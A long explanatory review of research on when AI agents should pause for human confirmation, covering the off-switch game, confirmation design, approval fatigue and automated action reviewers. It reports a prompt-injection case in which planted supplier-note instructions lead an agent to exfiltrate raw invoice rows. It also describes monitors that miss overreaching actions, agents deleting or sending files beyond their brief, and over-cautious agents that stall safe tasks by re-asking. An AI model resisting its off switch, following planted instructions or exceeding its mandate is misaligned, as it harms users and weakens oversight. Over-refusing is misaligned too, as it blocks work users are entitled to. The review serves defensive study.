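*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models. The agent lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and simulates the likely answers to a possible question. It asks only if the answers would improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In tests that included medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

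The simulated answers are based on what the user really wants. This is reasonable when the user has left out a detail, such as a shirt size. But a manager who has misread a quote will answer from her false belief, so an agent that reasons this way will overestimate how far it can rely on her confirmation.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine that tries to serve a person should let her overrule it. In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot can only assign a probability to each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

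A rational human allows the action only if *U* isn't negative, so by waiting, the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

In the payment example, *U* has a 98% chance of being $10,000 and a 2% chance of being −$500,000. Paying is worth −$200 on average, and refusing is worth $0. Deferring to a manager who never makes mistakes would be worth $9,800. Deferring to the manager in the example, who misses some errors, is worth $6,150 before subtracting the $5 for asking.

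The result assumes that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and that the human is good at choosing what serves her own preferences. If the robot knows *U* for certain, deferring is best only when the human is perfectly rational. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

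They also derive a formula for the case where the human sometimes errs and the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*, the gain from deferring is

Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

where π′ is the slope of π, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when the human's decisions depend more closely on how good the action is. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

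If a person approves everything, her approval doesn't depend on whether the action is good. Deferring to her gains nothing when the robot would have acted anyway, and does harm when the robot would rightly have held back.

The game's fallible human errs mostly when little is at stake. That assumption fits someone choosing between two nearly equal options, but not a manager who has misread a quote, since she may be just as sure of herself about $500,000 as about $500. The human in the game also knows what the action is worth and is judging the robot's proposal, whereas the manager gave the order herself and may not know what it is worth. It may also be a thief who is answering in her place.

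Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and proves that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models humans with limited rationality and still finds that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

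### When to check an agent's progress

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines long tasks in which the agent is the one likely to err. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. Asking the user to confirm every step is tedious, but checking only at the end may mean redoing most of the work.

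Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents. The supervisors typically looked at the result first. If something was wrong, they searched the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first error, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time until the next check, and a program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to stop.

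In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Checks at the calculated points cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, but those with a late error took 4.5% more.

Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The formula also counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need compulsory checks no matter how accurate the agent is, because the harm from a wrong payment can't be measured by the time it takes to redo the work.

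Their checks wouldn't help much with the manager's own error. She would compare the agent's payment with her instruction, see $500,000 in both places and approve it.

### Matching the response to what is missing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, explain how their checkpoint for tool calls matches each response to what the agent lacks.

| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
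| Specification: a required detail is missing | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when the company employs two Sarahs | Ask for that detail |
| Verification: the agent can't confirm something it relies on | It has restarted a server but doesn't know whether the server is running | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that fails |
| Authority: nobody has explicitly approved a high-impact step | "Pay a $5,000 bonus to Sarah Smith" | State the consequences and get explicit approval, or hand over |

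The limited check is useful to include in the cost comparison because it may catch an error without taking up anyone's time. In the example, opening the supplier's document would be worth $1,250 if it exposed half of the manager's possible mistakes. The specification check would not help here, since every field of the $500,000 payment is filled in.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones in which the user had already given approval. They compared ordinary agents, agents given a written request to be careful, and agents with the checkpoint.

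The written request sometimes kept models from completing safe tasks. With it, GPT-4o stopped in 83.3% of hazardous scenarios, up from 53.3%, but completed only 4.2% of safe tasks, down from 79.2%, because it kept asking for approval it already had. With the checkpoint, GPT-4o stopped in 90.0% of hazardous scenarios and completed 91.7% of safe tasks. Across all seven models, the checkpoint produced stopping rates that ranged from 87.5% to 90.8% in hazardous scenarios and completion rates that ranged from 75.0% to 91.7% on safe tasks.

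Part of the recovery could come from an extra instruction rather than the checkpoint, since those agents were also told not to ask again once the user had approved. With only 24 safe scenarios, each one moves the score by about four points.

The test also gives an agent credit for stopping even when stopping does no good. An agent that asks the requester to approve Sarah Smith's $5,000 bonus gets full marks even if the requester would approve anything, so the test does not measure *q* in the cost comparison.

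### What the comparison leaves out

Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *q* for a particular instruction. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that an agent with accurate confidence has a single best threshold for handing over a decision, and that systematic errors in its confidence raise the expected cost. These errors matter most when two options have similar expected costs. In the payment example, asking would still beat paying if the agent had overestimated *p* a thousandfold, but refusing would beat asking if the true *p* were three times the estimate. Rough estimates are therefore good enough to justify a $5 question about $500,000, but not to decide between asking and refusing.

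People don't always agree about which actions are risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The formula also assumes that asking never stops a proper payment. But the manager may be on a plane, or may lose her nerve and cancel a bill the company owes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a fallible adviser, in a setting where a junior AI model can hand over to a senior one. At the last step of a task, the junior should hand over only if its confidence is below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of handing over to the loss from an error. A junior that is more reliable than the senior should therefore carry on by itself.

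Losses to other people are also missing unless someone adds them to *L*. If a manager tells an agent to publish customers' medical records, the customers bear much of the harm, and her confirmation doesn't reduce it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that companies see the cost of interruptions at once, while the harm from unauthorized actions emerges later, affects several parties and is hard to trace to the agent. A company that estimates *L* from its own records will probably set it too low.

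One question can also delay another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several agents that share one person's attention and proved that no rule that considers each task separately is always best. One agent's question about a discount code can delay another's question about half a million dollars. They assume the person's answers are always correct, so in their work too many questions cause delays but not errors.

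According to *Oversight Has a Capacity*, every question draws on the same limited supply of attention, so reviewers start approving without thinking, and safety is highest when the agent asks about only some of the risky actions. If the 500 false alarms at the invented company tired the manager so much that she caught only 40% of her slips instead of 80%, the expected cost of asking about the $500,000 payment would rise from $3,655 to $6,455. Each needless question would then cost more than the $5 of her time, because it would also make her less likely to catch her next slip.

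## What a confirmation must show and ask for

The 63.5% of errors caught by the question about the $500,000 was calculated from invented numbers. How many errors a real question catches depends on what the person sees and what she has to do to answer. The common wording "Are you sure?" is a poor one because it gives her nothing to compare with what she had in mind.

### Why "are you sure?" fails

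In a well-known joke in Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things*, a user tells a computer to remove the file "My-most-important-work". The computer asks twice if the user is certain, and the user says yes both times. The computer then deletes the file, and the user swears.

Norman thinks the question comes at the wrong moment, because people who have just asked for something are usually certain they want it. They are also thinking more about the action than the object. The user in the joke does want to delete a file, so "yes" is an honest answer.

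*The Design of Everyday Things -- Including Software*, Duncan's 1991 review for programmers, describes the exchange as two monologues. Duncan complains that the computer's questions are about deleting the file when they should be about its name or, better, its contents. But the first question in the version he quotes does include the name. Seeing it again didn't help the user, who had just typed it, though seeing the contents might have.

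Norman also describes two ways he mistakenly tells his computer to close a window. In the first, he means to type a capital W but hits the shortcut for closing a window. A confirmation box appears, which surprises him, and he cancels. In the second, he has finished with some notes and decides to close them without saving, forgetting that a different window is active. The same box appears, but this time he expects it, doesn't read it and loses his work.

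He concludes that confirmations help with slips but do little against mistakes, though he admits that the second case involves both kinds of error. Surprise seems to matter as much as the type of error, which is another reason for an agent to ask for confirmation only when a payment is unusual.

Norman points out that a person with a mistaken plan can even become more confident in it by watching her actions closely, because they are consistent with the plan.

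Some designers make it harder to select Yes. UXmatters describes a Samsung camera on which anyone deleting all the photos has to move the selection from No to Yes before pressing OK. This guards against accidental presses and against the habit people soon form of accepting any one-key confirmation, but it doesn't help someone who wrongly believes the photos are already on a laptop.

### The Hawaii missile alert

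On January 13, 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency was running an unannounced drill during a shift change.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. A supervisor pretending to be from the military phoned the officers on duty and played them a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill", from the script for a real attack. One officer later stated in writing that he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise".

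The employee picked the template for a live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and he clicked yes. He would have seen the same question before a test. The software didn't show him the text of the message again, and it let one employee both issue and confirm the alert. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

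The FCC's recommendations included clearer prompts that distinguish live messages from tests. A prompt such as "This will send a LIVE missile warning to every phone in Hawaii" would probably stop an officer who had accidentally picked the wrong template. It would be unlikely to have stopped this officer if his statement was true, because he wanted to send a live warning.

Wiley was cautious about that statement because the officer had refused to be interviewed and might have known about the drill but chosen the wrong template. The FCC later accepted the officer's account. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the FCC's conclusion that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real".

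To correct a belief like that, a prompt must give the person a fact they lack, such as that a drill began two minutes ago. An AI agent could have searched the agency's emails and calendar for such a fact before asking, but it would probably have found nothing, because the night supervisor told the day supervisor about the drill only by word of mouth, minutes beforehand (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC testimony to the US Senate). But the other officers on duty had understood the recording, and McGinnis said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

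### Making the person supply a value

Doctors sometimes order drugs and tests by computer with the wrong patient's record open. This is usually a slip, because the doctor has the right patient in mind. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested two kinds of confirmation in a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions.

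Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a study that compared three groups of clinicians. One group saw a box with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to continue. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before opening the order screen. A control group had neither step.

Having clinicians confirm the patient's identity with a single click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and having them re-enter the patient's details cut the odds by 40%. A clinician who is thinking of Mrs. Jones, aged 71, may click past a box naming Mr. James, aged 45, but will have trouble typing his age from memory.

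Because Adelman and colleagues couldn't observe wrong-patient orders directly, they counted cases where a clinician cancelled an order within ten minutes and placed it again for another patient within the next ten. Of the 223 such cases they checked, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The measure leaves out the dangerous errors, which are the ones nobody noticed.

Re-entry also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), a report from a hospital in the Bronx, gives Adelman's figure as 6.6 seconds per session. Columbia University puts the frequency of wrong-patient orders at 58 per 100,000. If every session contained one order, clinicians would spend about eight hours typing identifiers for each wrong-patient order they avoided. The time would be lower if some sessions contained several orders, but it is still a good reason to ask for re-entry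 only when an instruction is unusual.

The Bronx hospital asked for the patient's initials and year of birth, and saw 35% fewer near-miss wrong-patient orders over eight weeks. But the confirmation box covered only about three-quarters of the screen, so clinicians could copy the answers from the record behind it. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* points out that someone who does this with the wrong record open will enter details that match that record, so the error gets through. Likewise, a manager who has to type "500000" under a line reading "$500,000" can copy the figure without checking that it is right.

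Hospitals have also reduced these errors without asking anything, by making patients harder to confuse.

| Change | What the clinician had to do | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box showing the patient's identity | Click once | 16% lower odds | Randomized trial |
| Re-entering the patient's identity | Enter initials, gender and age | 40% lower odds | Randomized trial |
| More distinct names for newborns, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson" for "Babygirl Jackson" | Nothing | 36% lower odds | Before-and-after comparison in one unit |
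| Photograph in the patient's record | Nothing | 40% lower odds | Comparison of orders with and without a photo in one children's hospital system |

The last result comes from *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024). *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also reports fewer errors with photographs, across more than 2.5 million orders. Patients with photographs may differ in relevant ways from those without, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Still, a photograph takes none of the clinician's time. An agent can do something similar for the engineer who confuses "clients-active" with "clients-archive" by showing "41,200 records, last changed four minutes ago", which describes a live database much better than its name does.

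### When a required answer makes no difference

Making people type something doesn't always help. Combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested two warnings about this combination on 1,963 clinicians. One group got a standard commercial alert that they could just read, and the other got an alert that they had to answer.

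Clinicians gave the intended response, which was not to reorder the drug, after 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of the alerts that required an answer. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high when an answer was required, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit or a considerable harm. Both groups received alerts, so the trial also can't show whether an alert is better than none.

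The kind of answer required may explain the difference from Adelman's trial. According to the warfarin trial's registration, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, prescribers had to give a "reason for override". Someone who has decided to prescribe both drugs can easily give a reason, and writing it down doesn't test any fact. But if a clinician has the wrong record open, entering the intended patient's age produces a mismatch.

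That comparison is an inference, because the two trials dealt with different errors. Strom's prescribers generally knew which drugs they were ordering, and some may have had good medical grounds. They were more like the manager who has decided to pay the bill than the one whose finger slipped. An agent that asks her "Why is this payment necessary?" will probably be told "Machinery" and learn nothing useful.

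Adelman's results can replace one invented number in the payment example, the 80% of slips that a question was assumed to catch. If a question caught only 16%, as the single click did, the expected cost of asking would rise from $3,655 to $8,135. At 40%, the rate for re-entry, it would be $6,455. Both are still lower than the expected cost of paying at once ($10,000) or refusing ($9,800). The agent's question may catch more slips than either hospital prompt, since those prompts appeared on routine orders and gave no hint that anything was wrong.

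### Reading an instruction back

In read-back, a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction to confirm it, and the controller listens for any difference. Hospital staff do the same with drug orders and test results given over the phone. Read-back compares what one person said with what the other heard, so it suits a noisy radio channel.

A read-back can't catch an error made after it. The captain in Alexander's reports who entered 3,000 feet instead of 8,000 could have repeated the clearance perfectly first. An agent should therefore read back the fields of the tool call it is about to make. Ordinary software should copy those fields from the call so that the language model can't paraphrase them.

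Reading an instruction back is also an unreliable way to catch the speaker's own error. It worked for Norman's "badminton" speaker but not for his van driver, so an agent shouldn't rely on repeating "$500,000" to someone who has just typed it. It could express the same amount in other terms, such as "about eight years of packaging bills". A manager who meant $5,000 would find it hard to mistake that for what she intended.

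### Showing what an agent's action would do

Most experiments with confirmations for AI agents concern actions that the agent chose, so the person is checking the agent and not herself.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The user can see the problem only if she connects the file to the earlier copying and to her own restriction.

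Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The precise details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
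| Log | The user's original restriction and all earlier steps, in time order, as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For report.csv, the summary stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The summary didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare the described transfer with the restriction, which appeared at the top of the screen in the user's own words.

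Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt. They were another 8.3 points lower with the summary, but the adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the summary may have added nothing. On requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary.

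The slight fall in approvals of proper requests would matter more in ordinary use, where few requests are malicious. If 20 requests in 1,000 were malicious and people behaved as they did in the experiment, switching from the plain prompt to the summary would stop about six more malicious requests and block about 57 more proper ones. That trade-off is worth accepting when half a million dollars is at stake, but probably not for routine emails.

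The volunteers also saw only accurate summaries. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no verdict on six. When they stopped the software from comparing actions with the user's restriction, it caught 30 of 80 multi-step violations, down from 69, and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning that a file is sensitive is evidently a poor substitute for a reminder of the user's restriction, such as "you said summary totals only".

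The same screen would help less with the $500,000 payment, which matches the manager's instruction. The screen would have to show her information from outside the instruction, such as the supplier's past bills.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 people. In the first, people used the standard display, a long record of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots, and often missed small errors that changed the result. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

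One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, though the browser showed only two. A confirmation based on the agent's own account can be wrong in the same way.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with a summary organized around what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had been reasonable.

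In the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). Those who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. These figures are rough because the study had so few people, but they suggest that a company shouldn't judge a new confirmation screen by how quickly its staff get through it or how much they like it.

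Asking people how sure they are is no better. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents and found that their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected results, but never ran the test that would have exposed the hidden defect. If the agent only asks the manager to "review the details", she has to guess which detail matters, so the agent should point to it.

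### Rewriting a bad confirmation

Suppose the packaging firm is called Marlow. A typical bad confirmation of the payment would be "You are about to pay Marlow Packaging. Are you sure?" Before asking, a more careful agent looks through Marlow's file. It finds a recent change of bank details and no bill for this amount, only a quote. It then writes:

> **I have not yet sent** today's payment of $500,000 to Marlow Packaging, account ending 4471. This is 100 times Marlow's usual monthly bill of about $5,000, and all your earlier payments went to a different account, ending 0925. The only document I can find with this figure is a quotation for machinery. I can't find an invoice or an order. The bank may not be able to recover the money once it is sent. To go ahead, I need the invoice number and the amount printed on the invoice. If you don't reply, I won't pay.

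Each part catches different errors.

| Part of the message | Slips | Mistakes | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | Choosing the wrong supplier | Few, since the target is the one she believes is right | A thief's change to the bank details, if the real manager reads the message |
| Size against the usual | Extra zeros | Few, since she expects machinery to cost more than boxes | An inflated amount planted in an invoice |
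| Source of the figure | A number copied from the wrong place | A quote misread as a bill | A demand that appears only in a planted line |
| What can't be undone | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself |
| Value from outside the message | An amount that differs from the real bill | A bill that doesn't exist | A thief who has no convincing invoice |

Asking for the invoice number is a better check than asking for a second yes, because the manager has to open the invoice to find it. If she typed two extra zeros, she will see $5,000 on the invoice. If she misread a quote, she will find that there is no invoice. The agent should check her answer against the company's records where it can, since otherwise it would accept any number.

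Before showing the manager any figure, the agent could also ask her how much Marlow should get and compare her answer with the instruction. This is closer to what Adelman's clinicians did, and it would catch the extra zeros. It would miss a misread quote, though, because the manager would enter $500,000 again.

The warning about recovering the money gives her a reason to read the rest carefully, but it doesn't reveal an error. None of these experiments tested such a warning separately. The best evidence is for making people supply a value, and it concerns slips. The line about the quotation follows from Norman's account of mistakes and from what happened in Hawaii, but no trial has measured how many managers would change their minds after reading it.

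Most payments need none of this. A confirmation this long for Marlow's usual bill would waste the manager's time, and she would learn to skim the next one.

A thief using the manager's account could answer this message with a forged invoice, and would also learn which details made the agent suspicious. So when the bank details have just changed, the agent should send the question to the phone number on file before the change, and say in the chat only that the payment is on hold.

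## Why people approve without reading, and how often to ask

A careful confirmation message is useless if the manager doesn't read it. If the agent has asked her about forty payments this month and all forty were correct, she may approve the next one without looking. Psychologists call this *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something repeated. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve things too often.

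### Habituation to browser warnings

Before AI agents, much of the evidence came from web browsers, which warn people before they open a page that may be dangerous. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users of Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox responded to more than 25 million of these warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

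| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the page may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the page may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies had convinced many security experts that users ignore nearly every warning, but most people obeyed five of these six.

People ignored warnings most often when the warnings were most likely to be false. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas an SSL warning often meant only that a harmless website was badly configured. Chrome also repeated its SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered the sites a user had accepted. This explains only part of the gap between the browsers. For example, Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, so its figure leaves out cases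 where people might have been more careful.

Chrome users clicked through the most common kind of SSL warning 81.8% of the time, and faster than they clicked through rarer kinds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates only 57.4% of the time, possibly because these appeared suddenly on sites that had always worked before.

Requiring more clicks didn't seem to help. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click as many times as they have to.

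Later researchers looked for habituation in the brain. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning. In 2018, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day working week for *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Attention to the warnings fell within each day and across the week. It partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

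People in the scanner saw 260 warnings a day, far more than anyone sees in ordinary life, so the researchers ran a second experiment. For three weeks, 102 students tried out phone apps and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, but they broke it more often as the weeks went by. Warnings that kept changing their appearance slowed this decline in obedience. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% improvement in attention and obedience.

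The students may also have been learning from experience, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a forbidden app. A manager who approves payment after payment without trouble likewise learns to expect no harm from approving.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before running most commands or changing files. In auto mode, a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

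Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a model to review an agent's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For other actions, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

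Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement against human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it.

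The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 that auto mode let through, so having a tester review whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for their low overall score, since they missed about 83% even at the start. They may have been in the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

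The last possibility is a serious weakness of the experiment, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they clicked through the warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers protecting their own databases would probably catch more than 13.6%.

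Anthropic was also testing its own product, using commands that were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did somewhat worse on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 sampled actions from ordinary work at the company.

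Still, people would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode's score. Working on their own projects might narrow that gap a good deal, but seems unlikely to close it.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm from an action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users had chosen their own setting, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm.

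### Approval in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they aren't reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, which shows that they will turn the agent down when they have an objection. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so these rejections don't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

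Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Software practitioners describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said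 that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

These figures are self-reported by volunteers, so the true ones are probably worse. The answers about when people pay attention may be more useful. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest possible attacks or weaknesses. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode" after "you only live once". In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. For instance,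 someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever is inside that script.

People publish accounts of disasters more often than accounts of uneventful use, so these reports can't show how often approval fails. Reviewers were only part of the problem, since the AI model's own errors contributed to the incidents in 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed in 218. Many reports involved more than one cause.

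### Ways to ask less often

**Asking only about consequential actions** gives people fewer prompts to read, and the browser figures suggest that people take warnings more seriously when the warnings are usually right. But any action wrongly classed as inconsequential goes ahead without confirmation, and the AgentAbstain results give little reason to trust the agent to classify actions correctly.

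**Asking once about a plan** gets people to think about the whole task while they can still change it. But the agent may not follow the plan. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents deleted files they were supposed to archive or rename. A plan to "pay this month's suppliers" would also look sensible to a manager who doesn't know that one of the invoices is forged.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking at the end instead. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes to files separate from the originals until the user has reviewed them all together. The user sees what the agent did, which is more informative than a command or a plan. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 and left the user to find it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. This works for files because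 software can hold the changes back, but the manager's review can't stop a payment the bank has already sent. One long review can also tire people as much as many short ones.

Letting an automated check handle routine cases had the best results in Anthropic's experiment, but some dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

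**Letting users set standing rules** might allow them to make careful decisions once instead of hurried ones all day. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and some paperwork. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

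One group approved or denied each action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve everything | Automated check | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
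| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their adjusted rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of people who approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference from the automated check was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

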